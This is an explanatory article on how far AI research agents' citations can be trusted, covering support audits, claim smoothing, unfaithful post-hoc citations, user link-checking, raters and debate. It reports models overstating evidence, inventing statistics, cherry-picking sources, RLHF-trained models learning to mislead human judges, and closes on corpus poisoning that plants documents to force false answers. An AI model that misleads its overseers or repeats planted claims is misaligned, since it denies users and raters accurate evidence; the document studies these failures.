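AI companies now also offer "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports with dozens of citations. These reports are much harder to check by hand than a chatbot's short reply. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, using queries from a pool of 130. For each citation, software checked whether the link worked. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts. The researchers calibrated the judge's fact-checking by reviewing 50 to 100 of those decisions.

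| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the cited links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. Search engines are good at finding pages on the right subject, but a page supports a claim only if it contains the same number, date or qualification as the sentence that cites it. On that test, the same models scored between 39% and 77%.

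These scores are probably harsher than a careful reader would give. The software also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, so a link meant for one sentence can count against several. It also judges each citation separately, so if a sentence needs two pages to support it, both citations could fail, whereas Liu and colleagues would have counted both as good.

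*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Because results vary so much between tests, comparisons within a single study are more reliable than any one figure.

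Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. With a limit of 2, cited pages supported GPT-5.4's claims 79% of the time. That rate fell to 46% with a limit of 10 and to 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80% to 58%. The average drop across the two models was 42 percentage points, while link and relevance scores stayed above 92% at every limit.

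Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which an agent with more passages to read may mix up which fact came from which page. They did not test that explanation directly, and *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) complicates it. That study found that systems that cite more documents tend to overstate their evidence more, but within any one system the number of documents made almost no difference. Allowing an agent more searches may change how it works in ways that a count of its sources doesn't capture. Either way, there is no good reason to trust a report more because it cites more sources.

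### Claims that are stronger than the evidence

The same study looked at a subtler error that citation scores often miss, which Singha Roy and colleagues call smoothing. An agent smooths when it reads mixed or limited evidence and writes a conclusion more definite or more general than the evidence allows. In one report, an agent wrote that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem caused by uneven data across institutions, but the cited papers showed that the method reduces the problem without eliminating it. A checker would find some support in those papers and might well mark the claim as supported.

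To detect smoothing, the researchers extracted the main conclusions from each report and had two AI agents search all the documents it cited. For each conclusion, one agent collected supporting evidence and the other looked for limits and contrary results. An AI judge then compared the conclusion with what both agents found and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The table gives results for one of the study's four sets of questions. A score of 3 or more counts as a material overstatement, and 4 or more as a severe one.

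| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Judging whether a claim is overstated is partly subjective. Two people who scored the same 73 claims gave identical scores 58% of the time and were nearly always within one point of each other. One of them agreed with 62% of the AI judge's "materially overstated" ratings. The true rates of overstatement may therefore be lower than those in the table, but the differences between systems are large.

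Some kinds of questions made smoothing worse. When a user asked which of two approaches was more promising, agents tended to pick one and drop the qualifications. Requests for broad overviews were also risky because an agent could turn a single finding into a statement about a whole field.

### Errors of retrieval and errors of synthesis

A citation can fail because the search supplied poor material or because the model misused good material. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems to find where they began. Each system divides the work among several AI agents. Searchers summarise pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. For 20 research questions, the study compared what each agent wrote with what it had received.

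Agents were fairly reliable when they handled one document at a time, but made many more mistakes when they had to combine documents and keep track of which fact came from which. In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the snippets taken from single pages had lost important context. When the same system summarised all the results of a search together, 62% of the sampled sentences had a mistake, as did 71% of those in the researchers' notes. These mistakes included invented content and missing or incomplete citations.

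In AI-Q's finished reports, 85% of errors originated with the orchestrator. About 31% of all errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults. TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model, failed more seriously. Its citations supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed them, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source. Yet on one common measure of report quality, it scored about as well as a system whose citations supported 28.5% of such sentences, so scores of this kind are a poor measure of whether the sources support the text.

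This method takes the retrieved pages as given, so it can't detect when a search missed the best document or returned an outdated one. But models also made errors on the FACTS reading test, where the prompt included the right document. Better search alone would leave many of these errors in place.

The boundary is less clear when an agent finds the right page but reads only a small part of it. GPT-5.6 Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. It opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. A limitation described halfway down a page would rarely appear in such an extract.

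Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited and asked them to write the reports again. For Sonnet 5, this reduced the share of materially overstated claims from 61% to 51%. Instructing the model to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, without providing the documents, reduced the share to 44%. Doing both reduced it to 25%. For Luna, doing both reduced the share from 29% to 12%.

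Hirsch and colleagues tried similarly simple fixes on AI-Q. Giving the orchestrator original snippets instead of the researchers' notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised recall by about as much. With only 50 questions, the gain in recall is small compared with the uncertainty, but neither change made the reports noticeably worse.

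### What has improved since 2023

Invented links have become much less common. In 2024, models without web access invented a large share of their medical references. Most leading models with search now produce working links more than 95% of the time, and some of the remaining failures occur because pages have moved or block automated visitors. In news, the EBU reported improvements since an earlier BBC study but cautioned that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

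Conclusions with no real basis in the sources also seem rare in the commercial systems. In the smoothing study, no more than 2% of these systems' claims received the worst score, which covers outright hallucination. QUEST, one of the open-source systems, reached 7% on one set of questions.

Support for specific facts has not improved as steadily. In the test of 14 models, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5. Overstatement persists in more recent models. About half of Claude Opus 5.5's conclusions were materially stronger than its sources supported.

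## Does a citation show what the model relied on?

A citation can link to a page that fully supports the answer even if the model got the answer from somewhere else. Suppose the fictional hospital's assistant tells a nurse that the limit for melovadine is 3,000 mg in 24 hours, and links to the 2026 formulary, which gives that limit. The model may have taken the figure from the formulary, or it may have produced the figure from its training and then linked to a file that agreed with it. The nurse sees the same sentence and link either way.

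The difference between citing a file and relying on it matters to whoever oversees the assistant. If the pharmacists lower the limit in the formulary to 2,500 mg, the assistant's answer will change to match only if the model takes its figure from that file. An auditor who finds the file sound has confirmed this one answer but has learned nothing about how the assistant produced it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, gave this distinction a causal definition. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

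- the cited document was among those the model retrieved;
- the document supports the claim;
- the document causally influenced the claim.

Audits of citation support test only the second condition. Wallat and colleagues illustrate what these audits miss with a hypothetical model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. It has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. Citing the first document is faithful if the model took the answer from it. If the model already had the answer in memory and picked that document because it matched, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation. A model that cited the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin" would also be post-rationalising, but its citation would be wrong, and anyone who opened the document could see that.

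### Systems that answer first and cite second

DeepMind's GopherCite wrote its answer before it selected a quotation, so its design allowed post-rationalisation. Menick and colleagues described this order as convenient because they could score an answer without considering its evidence, or supply a finished claim and have the model continue with a quotation. But the same ability would let the model find a quotation for a claim that came from its training.

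Some systems answer from memory and then search for support. Others read retrieved documents, write an answer, and then run a second, independent search for something to cite. Wallat and colleagues regard both kinds of citation as unfaithful by design. A model that writes its answer and citations together is more likely to cite faithfully, but is not guaranteed to.

Newer products still have this separation. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a system with a lead agent, search subagents and a citation subagent. A separate citation step may well find the page that supplied the fact, but it has to work this out afterwards.

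### Moving a citation by planting words

If a citation reflects what the model used, adding irrelevant text to the prompt should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained specifically for grounded answers. The model answered real users' questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then added a short phrase that the model had cited, typically about four tokens long, to a different passage and asked the question again.

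One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. When the researchers added the actor's name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage as well.

| Passage that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Share of these citing the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
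| One retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 of 1,344 | 12% |
| A relevant one the model had not cited | 476 of 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 525 of 829 | 55% |

The altered passages might have contained enough information to answer the question, in which case citing them would be reasonable. To check, the researchers gave the model an altered passage on its own. The model reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had the passages it originally cited. Most altered passages were therefore probably not real sources. But 30% to 43% is also surprisingly low, which suggests that the model's answers were unstable to begin with.

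The 57% figure is the share of doctored passages that a single model cited in one version of the test. It shows how strongly matching words attract citations, not how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations may have been faithful. The figure is easy to misread because the paper's abstract says that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies the number to current RAG systems in general.

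### A control for the planting test

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. A model might cite a passage even without the planted words, so they subtracted that rate:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

The second term is zero for a retrieved passage that the model had ignored, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model, run without randomness, repeats its original answer. When the researchers swapped in a passage from another question and planted nothing, models cited it in 17 of 7,625 cases.

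The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The researchers had chosen those passages because the model cited them, so the citation rate was 100% without any planting. With planting, the altered passage appeared somewhere among the citations 79% to 90% of the time, which would look alarming without the control. Wallat and colleagues avoided most of this problem by looking for citations attached to the planted phrase itself.

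Khan and Bhuyan's baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one case it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

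They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often planted words drew the citation to a retrieved passage that the model had previously ignored. The first three sets of questions use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

| Questions | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
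|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the baseline as giving roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three sets, but on QAMPARI the figure is closer to one in eleven. These rates are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for Command R+, probably in part because the citation formats differ. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement and could add another without dropping any, whereas Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so their models had to drop the original source to cite a new one. Wallat and colleagues also left out answers that no longer contained the phrase. If they had counted all 702 cases in the second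 row of their table, their rate would have been 39%.

Rewarding correct answers did not make citations more faithful. The study could probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, but it found no improvement that large. R-Search was slightly worse than the baseline on all four sets, although the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. One would expect this, because the agent gets the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty during training whenever planted words change a citation.

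The agents had learned to run their own searches but received five fixed passages here, so the result may not hold when they search freely. The planting test also has a less worrying interpretation. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model told to answer only from the passages could cite it simply to follow that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applied.

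### Removing, replacing and isolating a passage

Planting irrelevant text tests whether a model will cite it. To find out whether a cited passage influenced the answer, a tester has to change that passage and keep everything else the same.

The simplest way to test whether a model relied on a cited passage is to remove the passage. The tester measures how likely the model is to make the claim with the passage in the prompt, then again without it. *The Deterministic Horizon* scores a citation by the difference between the two probabilities. In its example, a compliance assistant cites paragraph 7 of a document for a regulatory decision, and the citation is valid only if removing paragraph 7 changes the decision.

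However, testing a citation by removing the cited passage can wrongly reject a good one. If the pharmacy newsletter also gave the 3,000 mg limit, the assistant could give the same answer without the formulary passage, even though it had originally drawn the figure from the formulary.

Replacement gives clearer evidence when it works. The tester changes 3,000 mg to 2,500 mg in the cited passage and asks again. If the answer becomes 2,500 mg, the model must be using the passage. The replacement has to be believable. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which uses the same method to check summaries, requires that it change the fact instead of rewording it, keep the same type of content and grammatical form, and remain plausible in context. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) automates the process for names and similar items. Its software finds the answer in the passage, draws another item of the same type from a bank,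 rejects it if its length is too different, and replaces every occurrence of the original answer.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Wallat and colleagues point out that a model might respond to an altered document by switching to other evidence or to its memory. The original citation could then have been faithful even though the answer stayed the same. They left this test for future work because it would require knowing what happened inside the model.

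The third test deletes every passage except the cited one. If the model is still likely to make the claim, the cited passage is sufficient for it. This result alone is weak evidence about whether the model relied on memory, because a model that has memorized the answer can produce it with almost any passage in the prompt.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, combine removal and isolation in one score. Let *r* be a statement in the answer, *C* all the text in the prompt's documents, and *E* the cited sentences. The necessity score is the drop in log-probability when the cited sentences are removed:

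necessity = log P(*r* | *C*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

The sufficiency score is the change when only the cited sentences remain:

sufficiency = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C*)

When the two are added, the term for the full text cancels:

total = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

Suppose the hospital's assistant says the limit for melovadine is 3,000 mg, an answer it gives with probability 0.60 when it has all five passages. The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

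| Cited passage | P without it | P with only it | Necessity | Sufficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 formulary; the model read the limit there | 0.06 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.29 | 2.59 |
| 2026 formulary; the model remembered the limit | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Newsletter about blister packs | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −2.48 | −2.48 |

In the first row, removing the formulary passage leaves the outdated 4,000 mg as the only general limit in the prompt, so the statement becomes ten times less likely. The necessity score differs between the first two rows, but an audit of citation support would give them the same mark because the cited passage contains the right figure in both.

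Chuang and colleagues used the total to choose better citations. Their system wrote an answer, generated ten sets of citations for each statement, and kept the set with the highest total. A set that cited nearly everything would also have a high total, because removing the cited text would leave the model with almost no evidence, so they limited the length of each set. They then trained the model to produce the better sets directly. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, training and selection together raised a combined measure of citation recall and precision from 73.8 to 79.1.

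That benchmark measures support, as judged by GPT-4o, so the gain doesn't show how much more faithful the citations became, but it does show that the two goals are compatible. Like GopherCite, the method chooses citations after the answer is finished, but it chooses them by their effect on the answer's probability. The faithfulness of a late citation therefore depends more on the basis for choosing it than on the timing.

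### What happens inside the model

Researchers who test only prompts and answers can only infer what a model used. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal steps that lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated fact. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

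The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After each change, they measured how strongly the model favoured the opening bracket of a citation over a full stop. If copying one component's values restored much of the preference for a citation, that component helped to produce it.

Much of the decision to cite depended on matching names. Early in its processing, the model linked "Uganda" in the question to "Uganda" in the document. Changing the internal values at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question's text was identical in both runs. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most important, as one would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. The decision to cite may therefore be partly separate from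 the production of the answer.

The researchers could also make the model cite more or less with little effect on its answers. Strengthening the components they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. A developer could presumably use this method to make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its documents.

The study tested one model with 8 billion parameters, and most of the analysis used a single short document. van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answer, so they could not measure how far that process overlaps with the one that produced the citation. Matching names is also a sensible way to find a relevant document, and a citation produced that way can still be faithful if the model also used the document for its answer.

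An overseer could ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one case, a document stated that the capital of France was Tokyo, and the model answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document from the model's cache, the internal record of text it has already processed, and asked for the answer's source. The model still named the document. In the main experiments, deleting or replacing the document after the answer never changed the reported source.

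The researchers next copied in the cached record of the question and answer from another run, which had the same wording but a different document. The report then always matched the other run. So the models were relying on a trace left from when they answered, not simply rereading the document to see whether it fitted the answer.

That is more encouraging than the findings on citations, but it doesn't make such reports reliable. The researchers kept only runs in which the model initially gave the expected report, so the perfect scores don't measure accuracy. The trace may also record only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. When given a document saying that the capital of France is Paris, the models reported it as their source, although they also answered "Paris" without it.

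### When support is enough

A reader might reasonably object that none of this matters if the cited page supports the answer. A doctor who knows a dose by heart may still look up the page to show a colleague, and the colleague is no worse off. Anthropic likewise promises developers that citations support the model's claims, not that they show what caused them.

The objection is right for a single fact that the reader checks. If the nurse opens the 2026 formulary, confirms that it is current and finds the 3,000 mg figure there, the nurse has good evidence for the dose, whatever happened inside the model. The citation works like a search result. The objection is weaker if the nurse sees a link to the formulary and trusts the answer without opening it. The formulary's reputation is a reason to believe that answer only if the answer came from the formulary, or if someone has shown that the assistant's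 citations are nearly always correct.

Support is also not enough for an auditor who wants to know what governs a system's decisions. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked seven open models to decide legal questions and name the authority behind each verdict. The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The researchers then kept each case's facts but swapped the authority for an unrelated one. On human rights and US Supreme Court cases, between 30% and 77% of verdicts changed. On a test that replaced a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe", at most 22% of verdicts changed.

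Some verdicts correctly stayed the same, since one set of facts can breach two articles of a treaty, and the text around the renamed precedent still described the case. Each test also used only about 30 cases per model. But an auditor reading only the explanations could not have told which verdicts depended on the law cited for them.

Correcting the file raises the same problem. When the pharmacy changes the limit in the file the assistant cited from 3,000 mg to 2,500 mg, it needs to know which answers will change too. If the assistant has been giving the figure from memory, it may continue to say 3,000 mg and cite another document that still agrees, such as an old leaflet.

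Tracing influence is harder still, because the document that shaped an answer may not be cited. Suppose someone adds a false claim about melovadine to a staff newsletter, and the assistant repeats it but cites a respectable guideline that uses similar words. An investigator who starts from the citation will examine the guideline and miss the newsletter. To find the real source, the investigator would need a log of every passage in the prompt and a way to rerun the question with each one removed.

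Wallat and colleagues propose that when no document shaped the answer, the model should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. This would lower a system's score on audits that count every uncited statement as a fault. It would also work only if the model could tell when it was relying on memory.

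## Do people check the sources, and does checking protect them?

Citations help people oversee a model only if somebody looks at the evidence behind them. Users could do this before they act on an answer, and so could the raters whose preferences developers use to train models. Research suggests that users rarely open the links, even though links make them trust an answer more. Raters are paid to look, but they see only the evidence the model selected, so a careful rater can still approve an answer that leaves out most of what is known.

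### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested whether citations alone make people trust an answer. They recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had each ask ChatGPT ten questions. Some participants saw plain answers, and others saw answers with one or five numbered citations. The researchers found these citations by searching Google for the text of the finished answer, so the cited pages did not influence it. For some participants, the researchers replaced the links with ones from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

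Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. In the paper's supplement, which separates relevant links from random ones, relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points and random links raised it by about 0.13.

The abstract says that trust increased "even when the citations were random", but the evidence for this is weak. The gain of 0.13 is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, and the paper doesn't test it separately. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

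Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides better evidence from a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust, and the researchers found no difference in trust between valid links and broken or invented ones. When they analyzed each question separately, the gain was statistically significant for only three of the nine. The two experiments may disagree about bad links because Ding and colleagues' random links showed an unrelated web address when someone hovered over them, whereas an invented reference can look right.

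Li and Aral also tried colouring the passages in which the model had low confidence. This lowered trust, even when the display also highlighted high-confidence passages. A company that wants users to trust its product therefore has a commercial reason to show links, whatever their quality, and hide uncertainty.

When Nakano and colleagues introduced WebGPT in 2021, they worried that it would add to automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. Suppose a model without citations gives 20 false answers in 100 and users accept 60% of the false ones, so they end up with 12 false beliefs. If citations help cut the false answers to 15 but users now accept 90% of those, they end up with 13.5 false beliefs, slightly more than before, even though the model is more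 accurate.

### How often people open the links

In the ChatGPT experiment, participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. That is a generous estimate, because moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as a check, even if the participant didn't read the page.

Participants who checked an answer also tended to trust it less, but this doesn't show that checking made them more cautious, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less. Participants who had checked a random link didn't rate later answers noticeably lower, so a bad citation apparently did little to reduce their trust in the system.

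People check even less in everyday searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 900 US adults' browsing from March 2025. When a results page included an AI summary, they clicked one of its cited sources in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked a result in 15% of visits. The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers tracked only the first three sources in each summary and collected the summaries the following month.

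Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, which could explain part of the gap. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted the same data for the wording of the query and each person's habits. People still clicked less when a summary appeared, although such data can't show that the summary was the cause.

AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites in a randomized experiment. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 US users install a browser extension that removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. On searches where Google produced an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't. That is a drop of about 38%, and Agarwal (2026) presented an updated estimate of 40% in July.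 In a survey afterwards, the two groups were about equally satisfied with their searches.

That experiment counted clicks anywhere on the results page, so it shows that summaries lead people to visit fewer sources, but it doesn't measure how often people check a summary. Not clicking also isn't always a lapse, since someone who looks up a film's release date may have no reason to verify it.

People don't seem to check sources much more when they are asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. The study is very small, and it used chatbots from mid-2025.

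Surveys give higher figures than Pew's 1%. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of people across 27 countries and territories say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% use chatbots for news at all, so a little under half of these users say they click regularly. They are also more likely than people who get news from search engines or social media to say they click to verify something. Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (2026) reports a UK survey, conducted by Ipsos for a publishers' association, in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. People may overstate how often they check, and those who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in it. Both could help explain why the survey figures are so much higher.

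### Preferring answers with more citations

Developers can also learn what users like by asking them to choose between answers. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots at a time and voted for the response they preferred. Nearly all the chatbots could search the web. Across 12,652 votes, responses with more citations tended to win.

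The researchers then used an AI model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. They estimated how strongly each kind of citation went with winning, using a model in which the chance that response A beats response B depends on the difference between their scores, *s*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.27. If two responses were otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in either kind of citation, on the study's scale, would give the response with more of them about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

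These are correlations, and a response with many citations may be better in other ways. Longer responses also won more often, for example. But a developer who trained a model on votes like these could end up rewarding it for adding citations, with little extra reward for choosing ones that support the text.

### Two trials out of ten

Paid raters can do better than casual voters because developers can tell them to check the references, as OpenAI did for WebGPT. But Nakano and colleagues warned that their method still encouraged the model to "cherry-pick references" that raters would find convincing, even if these gave an unfair picture of the evidence.

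Suppose ten equally large trials have tested whether the fictional painkiller melovadine helps patients leave hospital sooner after knee surgery. In two of them, patients who took it went home two days earlier on average. The other eight found no difference. Averaged over all ten trials, the benefit is (2 × 2 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 0.4 days. A nurse asks an assistant with web search whether the drug speeds up recovery, and the model might give either of these answers:

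| | One-sided answer | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Trials found that patients on melovadine went home two days sooner. | Two trials found a benefit of two days, but eight found none. |
| Trials cited | The two favourable ones | All ten |
| Statements with full support | 100% | 100% |
| Citations that support the text | 100% | 100% |

The one-sided answer passes every check of its citations. Both links work, both trials are real, and the answer reports each one accurately. The citations could also be faithful, since the model may well have taken the figure from those two trials. If the nurse reads both trials in full, the answer will look even better. The nurse would have to search to find the other eight trials, which is the work that citations are supposed to save.

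Even a stricter audit could miss the problem. When Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether AI research agents overstated their evidence, they looked for contrary results only in the documents each report cited. In this case, that would mean looking only in the two favourable trials.

The model may have left out the other eight trials because the search returned only the favourable ones, or because the nurse asked *why* melovadine speeds recovery, which invites evidence that it does. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question, which they saw as an early sign of cherry-picking. They expected the problem to grow with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions.

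### How training can favour one-sided evidence

WebGPT's reward model, which predicted raters' preferences, turned scores into probabilities with the same formula that Search Arena used. Suppose it gives the one-sided answer a score of 1.5 and the balanced answer 1.0, because raters tend to like definite answers and can't see which trials are missing. The formula then predicts that raters would prefer the one-sided answer 62% of the time.

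WebGPT wrote up to 64 answers and showed only the one with the highest score. If the two best candidates were a one-sided answer and a fuller one, and raters modestly preferred the one-sided kind, users would get the one-sided answer every time. Raters who value a full account of the evidence could push the scores the other way.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on raters' preferences, makes them more misleading. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After the training, models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing people that they were right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming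 problems. On the reading questions, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

That result is now disputed. Other researchers later examined the code and reported serious bugs, which they said made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. Nakano and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on it, because a rater who can't see the missing evidence can't penalise a model for leaving it out.

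### Debate as a remedy

Nakano and colleagues suggested that debate could reduce cherry-picking. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to judge questions that are too hard for them alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which made the better case. In the melovadine example, the second system could win by quoting the eight trials that the first one left out, even if the rater didn't already know about them.

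In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about a text they can't read. Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and software marked the quotations that matched the story word for word. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, presumably because the story contained more evidence for the correct answer.

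Results since then have depended on the task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read, but results were mixed on other tasks, where the judge often did as well answering alone. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people judging disputed claims about COVID-19 were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single AI system.

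A more theoretical objection is that a dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that its honest opponent can't find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate designed to prevent this, but its guarantee holds only under certain mathematical assumptions.

Debate probably suits raters better than users. People who rarely click on a summary's sources are unlikely to read two AI systems arguing about it. Developers could still train a model with debates, and users would then get better answers without reading the debates.

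Debate also assumes that the debaters can find the relevant evidence and that it is genuine. In the experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, the corpus was a single story that contained the answer, and both debaters had the genuine text. On the web, the second debater first has to find the eight unfavourable trials. If both debaters receive the same five passages from one search, those trials may never appear, so each debater should be able to run its own searches. Even that won't help if the manufacturer never published the trials. The software that verifies quotations can't reveal missing trials, because it confirms only that the quoted words appear on a page, and it would also confirm a quotation from a fake trial.

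## How much planted text does it take to change an answer?

One short document is often enough. In several recent experiments, researchers added a single passage to a collection and made a model give a false answer of their choice to more than half of the questions they targeted. This is called corpus poisoning, which means placing or altering documents so that a system retrieves them and repeats their claims.

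The attacker in these experiments can add a few documents but can't change the model, the retriever or the user's question. It could be someone who edits a Wikipedia page or sets up a website, or an employee who uploads a file to a company's internal collection.

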